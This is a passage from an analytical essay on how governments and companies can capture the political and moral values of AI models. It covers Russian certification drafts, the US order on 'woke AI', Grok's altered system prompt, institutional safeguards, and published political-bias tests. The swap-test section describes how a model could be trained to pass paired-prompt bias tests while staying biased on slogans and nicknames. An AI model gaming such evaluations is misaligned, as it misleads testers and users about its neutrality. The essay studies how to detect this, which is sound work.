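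Dmitry Galantsev, a lawyer, told Vedomosti that the main danger was that officials would apply the criteria selectively because they were subjective. He wanted several competing laboratories and an appeals panel from outside the industry. The draft lets developers challenge results but has dropped the competing laboratories.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States does not certify the values of AI models, but its government has used its purchases to influence how they behave. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers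 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of an ideology and lists ideas it associates with DEI, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini had produced images of this kind in February 2024, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for cases where a range was plainly wrong. Google had applied a progressive value with too little care, and users across the political spectrum could see the mistake.

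The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Contracts for language models must include the two principles. Vendors must supply documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that guide the model, but are supposed to avoid demanding its weights. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke the principles and did not correct the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

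Supporters regard this as an ordinary condition of sale, since the government is spending public money and can insist on accurate tools, while companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the Associated Press that the order neither requires nor forbids particular answers, and called it the opposite of China's approach. The rule also covers only what a vendor does "deliberately," so a vendor does not break it just because its model has picked up a bias from the web.

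Critics doubt that companies will maintain one model for the government and another for the public, so a rule on government purchases could also change the model the public uses. Jim Secreto, who worked at the Commerce Department under President Biden, called the order a softer but still coercive way to push companies to censor themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it would discourage developers from correcting biases against minorities.

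The critics' strongest point is about the order's choice of example. An order against ideology in general would apply equally to a model that promoted nationalism, but this one describes only DEI in detail. Some of the ideas it lists are also subjects of empirical research, so a model could accurately summarise studies on hiring discrimination and still look ideological to an official who has read the order. Supporters can fairly reply that the guidance relies mostly on disclosure and does not prescribe answers, which leaves the US government with much less control over individual answers than the Chinese government has. The order, the guidance and many contracts are public, but there is no public record of what a vendor quietly removed before bidding.

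### Controlling updates

A certificate applies to a model as it was on the day of the test. Developers change models often, and Russia's draft rules require the developer of a national model to be able to retrain it freely, including in ways that alter its functions and properties. A company could pass the test and then make the model more or less nationalistic. Galantsev and Ivankov both raised this problem in August and called for retesting after updates. If officials could choose which updates to retest, they could use the threat of a new test to influence a developer whose model had already passed.

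An owner can change a model's politics much faster than a ministry can. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each request. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

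Musk intervened openly two months later. On 10 July 2025, after Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead, a concern Musk has often expressed. The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that by 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half.

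Millions of users received a different answer because Musk disliked the old one, although xAI advertises Grok as a seeker of truth. His defenders could say that he was correcting a bias Grok had learned from its training data, and that every company adjusts its models. He also acted in public, which most executives do not. If xAI had sold Grok as a model of a moral tradition and changed it in the same way, while the tradition's adherents had no means to object, that would have been political capture. The published prompts let outsiders see part of the change, but if a company retrained the weights instead, they would have no text to compare.

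### Telling capture from inherited bias

Biased answers alone do not show whether anyone intended the bias. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that leading chatbots criticise democratic leaders much more readily than authoritarian ones. Developers might have deliberately trained their models to be careful about governments that punish critics. The models might equally have picked up the bias from the press, which publishes far more criticism of leaders in countries where journalists are free to write it.

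Comparing models can help separate the effects of censored training text from other causes. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, where they had a wider range of sources to learn from, which suggests that censored training text is not the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality is unlikely to explain it.

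Together with the legal duty to uphold core socialist values, this is good evidence that companies deliberately limit their models' answers. It does not prove that an official ordered any particular refusal, because a company that fears failing an unexplained test will add its own restrictions. Responsibility for a refusal depends on whether an official ordered it or the company chose it, even though the result is the same for the user.

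The timing of a change is also evidence of its source. Training data does not normally change a chatbot's view of Western civilisation overnight, so a sudden shift like Grok's points to an instruction or new training. A gradual lean that appears in models from rival companies and different countries, such as the secular answers on *The Economist*'s map, is more likely to come from shared data and methods.

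Inherited bias can also become deliberate. A developer who trains on Chinese text without knowing how much of it comes from state media has made a mistake or simply used the text that was available. Once Stewart and colleagues have published their findings, a developer who changes nothing is choosing to keep the bias, though perhaps only to save money. If a ministry then wrote a benchmark that gave the model's biased answers full marks, and kept dissenting adherents from contesting it, the bias would serve the ministry's aims in the tradition's name without any change in the model's answers.

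## Safeguards against capture and their limits

A ministry that drafts the principles, tests AI systems against them and certifies the systems can approve its own reading of a tradition at every stage. Giving these jobs to separate bodies makes that harder. For example, an association of Confucian scholars could draft the principles, a university could design and grade the tests, and a public office could issue the certificates.

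Anyone who wanted a distorted model approved would then need all three bodies to cooperate. If a group had a 30 per cent chance of gaining control of each body, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of controlling all three (0.3³). The chances are not independent if one minister appoints or pays them all, because the group then needs to control only the minister. In Russia, for instance, the government decides who may test models for traditional values.

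Separation gives much less protection against a group that wants to keep rival models out, because any one body can block a model by refusing it. With the same 30 per cent chances, the group would control at least one of the three bodies about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Adding a fourth body would raise this to 76 per cent. Developers therefore need written reasons for a refusal and the right to a second test elsewhere. CNews reports that Avandoc designer Alexey Borshchov wanted testers to record the model's version and the test settings so that others could reproduce the result. Without that record, a second laboratory could not show that the first was wrong.

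### Seats for dissenting adherents

Protected seats reserve places on a panel for dissenting adherents, so a government cannot appoint only scholars who agree with it. If dissenters hold four seats out of twelve, the other eight members can still outvote them. Dissenters therefore need powers that don't depend on winning votes, such as publishing a minority opinion beside each principle or adding their own cases to the test.

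The value of reserved seats depends largely on who fills them. In 1932 Britain planned to let the groups in India now known as Dalits elect some provincial legislators separately from other Hindus. Gandhi fasted in protest, and Ambedkar reluctantly accepted a compromise, the Poona Pact. The pact raised the number of reserved seats from 71 to 148, but it let all voters in a constituency choose among candidates whom Dalit voters had shortlisted. Ambedkar later complained that caste Hindus used their larger numbers to elect compliant Dalits.

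A ministry could do the same by giving the protected seats to its mildest critics. Dissenting groups could choose their own representatives instead, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify, and a government could set up a dissenting group of its own. Fixed seats also reflect older disputes and can leave out newer ones. For example, a panel with seats for Guo's and Liu's followers might have none for young women who object to both.

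### A public record and a date for revision

For each principle, drafters can publish the passages it relies on, the readings they rejected and why, and a case in which the readings lead to different answers. Under "historical memory", they would state whether a pupil whose great-grandfather was shot by Stalin's police may tell her class how he died. An official who later wanted the opposite answer would have to change the entry in public, which makes it harder to select parts of a tradition quietly. Edelman and colleagues list capture by political slogans among the bad outcomes of writing values as plain text, but attaching a worked case to a slogan makes it much less useful to a government.

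A group could hide an important choice among thousands of entries in the record. It could also describe a rejected interpretation so badly that nobody would support it, so dissenters should describe their own position. The record doesn't prove that developers trained the model on the published principles, so testers should test the deployed model on the cases and on unpublished variants of them. In a country that punishes critics, the record should include the arguments without naming the people who made them.

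Scheduled revision prevents a group that once controlled the panel from keeping its reading in force indefinitely. It also lets the panel correct honest mistakes and keep up when a tradition's teaching changes. But a well-organised group can prepare for the date and take over the revision. Staggered terms slow this down. If a government fills four of the twelve seats every two years, it needs two rounds of appointments to win a majority.

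The panel also needs a rule for when it cannot agree on a revision. If the old text stays in force, those who benefit from it can refuse to compromise. If the text lapses, the model falls back on the values its developer gave it, which may be what the community was trying to escape.

### Choosing another interpretation, or none

Controlling the official version of a tradition matters less if users can switch to another interpretation or turn the tradition off. The student who hates their degree course could compare a strict council's model with one that stresses the child's duty to remonstrate, and then ask a model with no Confucian training.

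Governments can remove this choice by allowing only certified models in schools or public services, as Russia's law permits. Parents may choose the settings on a family account. Many users will keep the default because they don't know that adherents dispute it, so a model should mention serious disagreements even to users who never look for an alternative.

If every faction has its own AI model, its members may never hear the other side's reasons. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, prefer one AI source that everyone trusts to conflicting sources, each trusted by one of several mutually hostile groups. A common model reduces the risk of isolation, but it also gives anyone seeking political control a single target.

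Varshney's open library of adapters would make it easy for both dissenters and those seeking political capture to choose a model's values. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research by David Rozado in which light fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. A nationalist party could train an adapter on its own selection of the epics, label it "Hindu" and upload it.

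Defenders of openness can reply that the party's version would be one among many, and that capture requires shutting the others out. Closed models would not stop a government either, since it can train its own or pressure a company. This reply is convincing as long as nobody controls distribution. But a government can install its version on school computers and block the rest, and a rich party can upload fifty near-copies to make its reading look like the consensus.

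A library could require each adapter to name its interpreters and sources, so that users know whose interpretation of dharma it reflects. The library should not decide who may use the word "Hindu", because anyone trying to capture it would want control of that decision. The labels cannot be checked from the weights alone. Varshney distinguishes providers that release only weights from those that also disclose their training data and methods, and warns of "open-washing", in which companies exaggerate how open they are.

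### A rights floor

Even open debate can produce a cruel result, so a system also needs a rights floor. Developers could enforce it as a hard constraint, and someone other than the tradition's interpreters should test it. For a model that gives advice, the floor might forbid the model from helping anyone arrange a forced marriage, or from hiding from a frightened user that a shelter could take them in. It would still allow the model to explain what a tradition teaches about marriage.

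Critics have long regarded the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the obvious source for minimum standards, as expressing a particular moral outlook. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting it, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned against a declaration based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The Declaration passed in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained after objecting to equal rights in marriage and to the right to change one's religion.

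The drafters were more varied than this criticism suggests. P. C. Chang of China drew on the Confucian idea of *ren*, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Muslims disagreed about the right to change religion, which Pakistan's foreign minister, Zafrullah Khan, defended by citing the Quran. Khan belonged to the Ahmadi movement, and in 1974 Pakistan amended its constitution to declare Ahmadis non-Muslim. A floor that relied only on officially recognised Muslims would therefore exclude him.

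A floor could instead start from the minimum duties that traditions already contain. Hinduism has sādhāraṇa-dharma, its common duties such as non-harm. The Muslim jurist al-Ghazali held that the law protects five essentials: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Mencius thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and he built his account of human goodness on that feeling. Adherents have their own reasons to support a floor built from such duties.

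The overlap between traditions is small. Most condemn killing the innocent, but far fewer have taught that women and men have equal rights in marriage or that believers may leave the faith. Adherents can also argue that a particular duty overrides a common one, as Rama's defenders did to justify his killing of Śambūka. A floor needs to explicitly override such duties, and some adherents will see this as a rule imposed from outside.

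Both approaches take a moral position. A thin floor accepts some treatment that members of the community reject, while a fuller one overrules some of the community's authorities. Designers can reduce the dispute by appealing to treaties a country has ratified, as Charter 77 did in Czechoslovakia. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are all parties to the UN convention on discrimination against women, but a government's ratification doesn't show that a religious community agreed.

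People who want to capture an AI system's values can accept a minimum set of rights and then weaken it with exceptions. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which a conference of Muslim governments adopted in 1990, made all its rights subject to Islamic law. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the power to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors. The best protection is to attach test cases to each right, including cases that show who may claim it and against whom. Even a strict minimum would allow a model to respect everyone's rights while quietly praising the ruling party.

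### Minorities within minorities

People whom a tradition treats badly often want to stay in it. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. The Pueblo's rules gave membership to children of men who married outsiders but not to children of women who did. Her children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, but they could not vote there. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear her discrimination claim, largely to protect the tribe's self-government.

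The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that defenders of group rights had ignored inequality within groups, especially at home. Giving a group control over family life often gives that control to the group's men. She wanted young women included in any negotiation over group rights, because older women sometimes help to maintain the rules that harmed them. Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim legal scholar, replied that Okin judged other women's traditions as an outsider who didn't know them well enough. Al-Hibri's objection would also apply to AI designers who set minimum protections for women without consulting those women, though Okin's advice on whom to consult partly answers it.

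In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit its own members' freedom. He argued that liberals can support external protections but should object to internal restrictions. A group's right to refuse a foreign company's model would be an external protection, while barring members from using any model except the group's would be an internal restriction. Susan Moller Okin thought this distinction missed much of the pressure on women because that pressure comes from families rather than formal rules.

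Kymlicka was also reluctant to let a state impose liberal rules on a people it had conquered, except in extreme cases such as slavery. He preferred to support reformers inside the group. The Pueblo's history gives some support to both sides. Its members voted to change the membership rule themselves, but not until 2012, 34 years after Martinez lost her case.

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority within a single area of life so that women would not have to choose between their culture and their rights. For example, a religious community might decide who is married, while the state divides the property after a divorce. If one authority fails a member, she can turn to the other on that matter without leaving the community. The risk of losing her gives both authorities a reason to treat her better.

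Developers could borrow this idea. A model could give a student Confucian advice about studying while following general rules on violence, debt and confidentiality, and the student would not have to renounce anything. The boundaries would be hard to draw, since the student's loans fall under the rules on debt but are also part of what the student owes the family. Anyone seeking to capture the system would try to classify as many questions as possible as matters for the tradition.

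A government can also use a rights floor against a minority. In 1985 India's Supreme Court awarded maintenance to Shah Bano, an elderly Muslim woman whose husband had divorced her. Muslim clerics protested, the Congress government passed a law limiting such awards, and Shah Bano renounced hers under pressure. The BJP then used her case to campaign for one civil code for all Indians, and some feminists who had long wanted such a code became wary of it. Her claim was just, regardless of who exploited it. A fair floor would also have to apply to the majority's family customs and give a woman in her position help she could accept in private.

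### Changing only who benefits

Testers can check directly for favouritism with a swap test, which keeps the act the same and changes who benefits. For example, a case might describe a village head who tells families that harmony requires everyone to vote for the same party. One version names the governing party and the other names the opposition. Testers ask the model whether the tradition would consider the act acceptable, doubtful or wrong. If its answer is "acceptable" for the governing party and "wrong" for the opposition, it has favoured the governing party.

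Suppose testers try 200 matched pairs and get these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 110 |
| Harsher on the opposition | 80 |
| Harsher on the government | 10 |

Models vary their answers, so some pairs would be unequal even without favouritism. If chance alone produced the 90 unequal pairs, they should split about 45 to 45. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the result, is √(90 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.7. The 80 pairs that were harsher on the opposition are 35 more than expected, or 7.4 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

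The size of the bias also matters. The model was harsher on the opposition in 40 per cent of all pairs and on the government in 5 per cent, a difference of 35 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 90 unequal pairs came from nine stories with ten small variants each, and the variants of each story always gave the same result, testers would have only nine independent results, eight harsher on the opposition and one harsher on the government. That is only 2.3 standard deviations from an even split, so testers need many different stories.

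Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, whom Phan and colleagues cite, ran a similar comparison. They found that language models were more likely to label a hypothetical attack as terrorism when the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than when the attacker was Christian or left-wing, which would trouble people on both sides of American politics.

Swapping the parties in a test case is fair only if nothing else that matters morally changes. In Confucian ethics, a ruler and a minister have different duties, so a model might correctly judge a governing politician more strictly than an opponent. Testers can handle this by inventing a country where each party governs in half the cases, which lets them swap the party names without changing the roles.

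Paired-prompt tests check for political bias by swapping one party's name for another's and comparing the model's answers. Whoever has captured a model could train it to pass by treating the official party names equally, while leaving it biased in its responses to leaders' nicknames or slogans. Testers should therefore keep some pairs secret and write new ones after each update. They should also swap caste, sex, religion and school of thought, because a model that treats every party equally can still produce advice that Dalits should accept their caste status.

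The swap test cannot find a bias that favours no named party. Suppose a model's answers present obedience to whoever governs as a requirement of harmony. Its verdicts on protests against either party would be equally negative and could match within all 200 pairs, but they would help every government in office. To find this bias, testers would have to change the act and keep the parties the same, then compare the model's verdicts on protest and obedience with those of a panel that includes dissenters.

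### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025, while they were under pressure from Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's test appeared as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that companies still didn't know how to comply with the president's order. By publishing scores, the two companies had something to show officials.

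OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
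- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, while OpenAI reported that GPT-5's scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, and strongly charged liberal questions produced more of it than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so that figure is a poor guide to how often its answers to political questions are biased.

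Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican alternative. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether both answers are equally helpful and detailed, and separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

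| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The choice of grader also affected the results. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of judgements, but according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Human graders had agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time in a similar test, so the models were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since they may share blind spots.

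In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 98.3 per cent on the test without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. The grader was again a Claude model. Much of the gain came from requests for funny political stories and persuasive arguments. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) cites the company's 2025 test but gives no new scores.

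Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders could rerun the test. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, reran it on newer models. They also wrote a stricter test that compares the tone and framing of answers about 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms.

| Model | Anthropic's test | Similar tone and framing |
|---|---|---|
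| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

A model can therefore help both sides and still write about them quite differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular laws and movements, but gave a ten-point criticism of Christianity. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat such paired requests alike. Its score on tone and framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82 to 98 per cent. The gain on Anthropic's test suggests the model learned more than the wording of its training prompts.

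All these tests rely on a neutral baseline, but each defines it differently. OpenAI uses its own Model Spec, illustrated with model answers that the company wrote. Anthropic uses equal treatment of two American political sides, and acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Phan and colleagues trained their model towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by another AI system. If the left-leaning answer is 8 steps from the centre and the right-leaning one is 4, the midpoint is 2 steps left of centre. The researchers acknowledge that a model would learn to treat such a skew as balanced. They also pair Islam with the left and Christianity with the right, which would make little sense in Pakistan.

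When experts set the standards for an AI system, capture can happen through the choice of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes separate standards of neutrality, written by senior experts, for factual questions, loaded questions and requests to argue for one side. These standards closely follow the norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations. The paper does not claim that its definitions are the best. In a country whose government has captured those institutions, the same method would measure how well a model follows the government's norms.

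Stray and colleagues define neutrality by the approval of people who disagree, rather than by a fixed midpoint. An answer counts as neutral if opposing groups approve of it about equally and no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions on some of 20 disputed issues and rate AI answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. For answers with a paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68.

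This method doesn't require a single left–right scale, so testers could use it with Confucians who disagree about the stolen sheep. However, its baseline is whatever people currently believe. If a government had spent twenty years teaching children its version of a tradition, equal approval would reflect that teaching. Some participants also rejected balance altogether, including one who said that there were not two sides to the question of school vouchers.

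Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, covering only American politics and using no human raters. Anyone can inspect and rerun Anthropic's test, but the other complaints are fair. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and announced its own result. Separating drafters from testers is supposed to prevent this.

A perfect score on an even-handedness test would show little about whether a model represents a tradition faithfully. When a user asks what the Church teaches about abortion, a Catholic model should not argue for and against it with equal conviction, but a Confucian model should give both sides of the dispute over whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep. Adapting the test requires someone to decide which questions the tradition has settled, and anyone trying to capture the model politically would want to make that decision.
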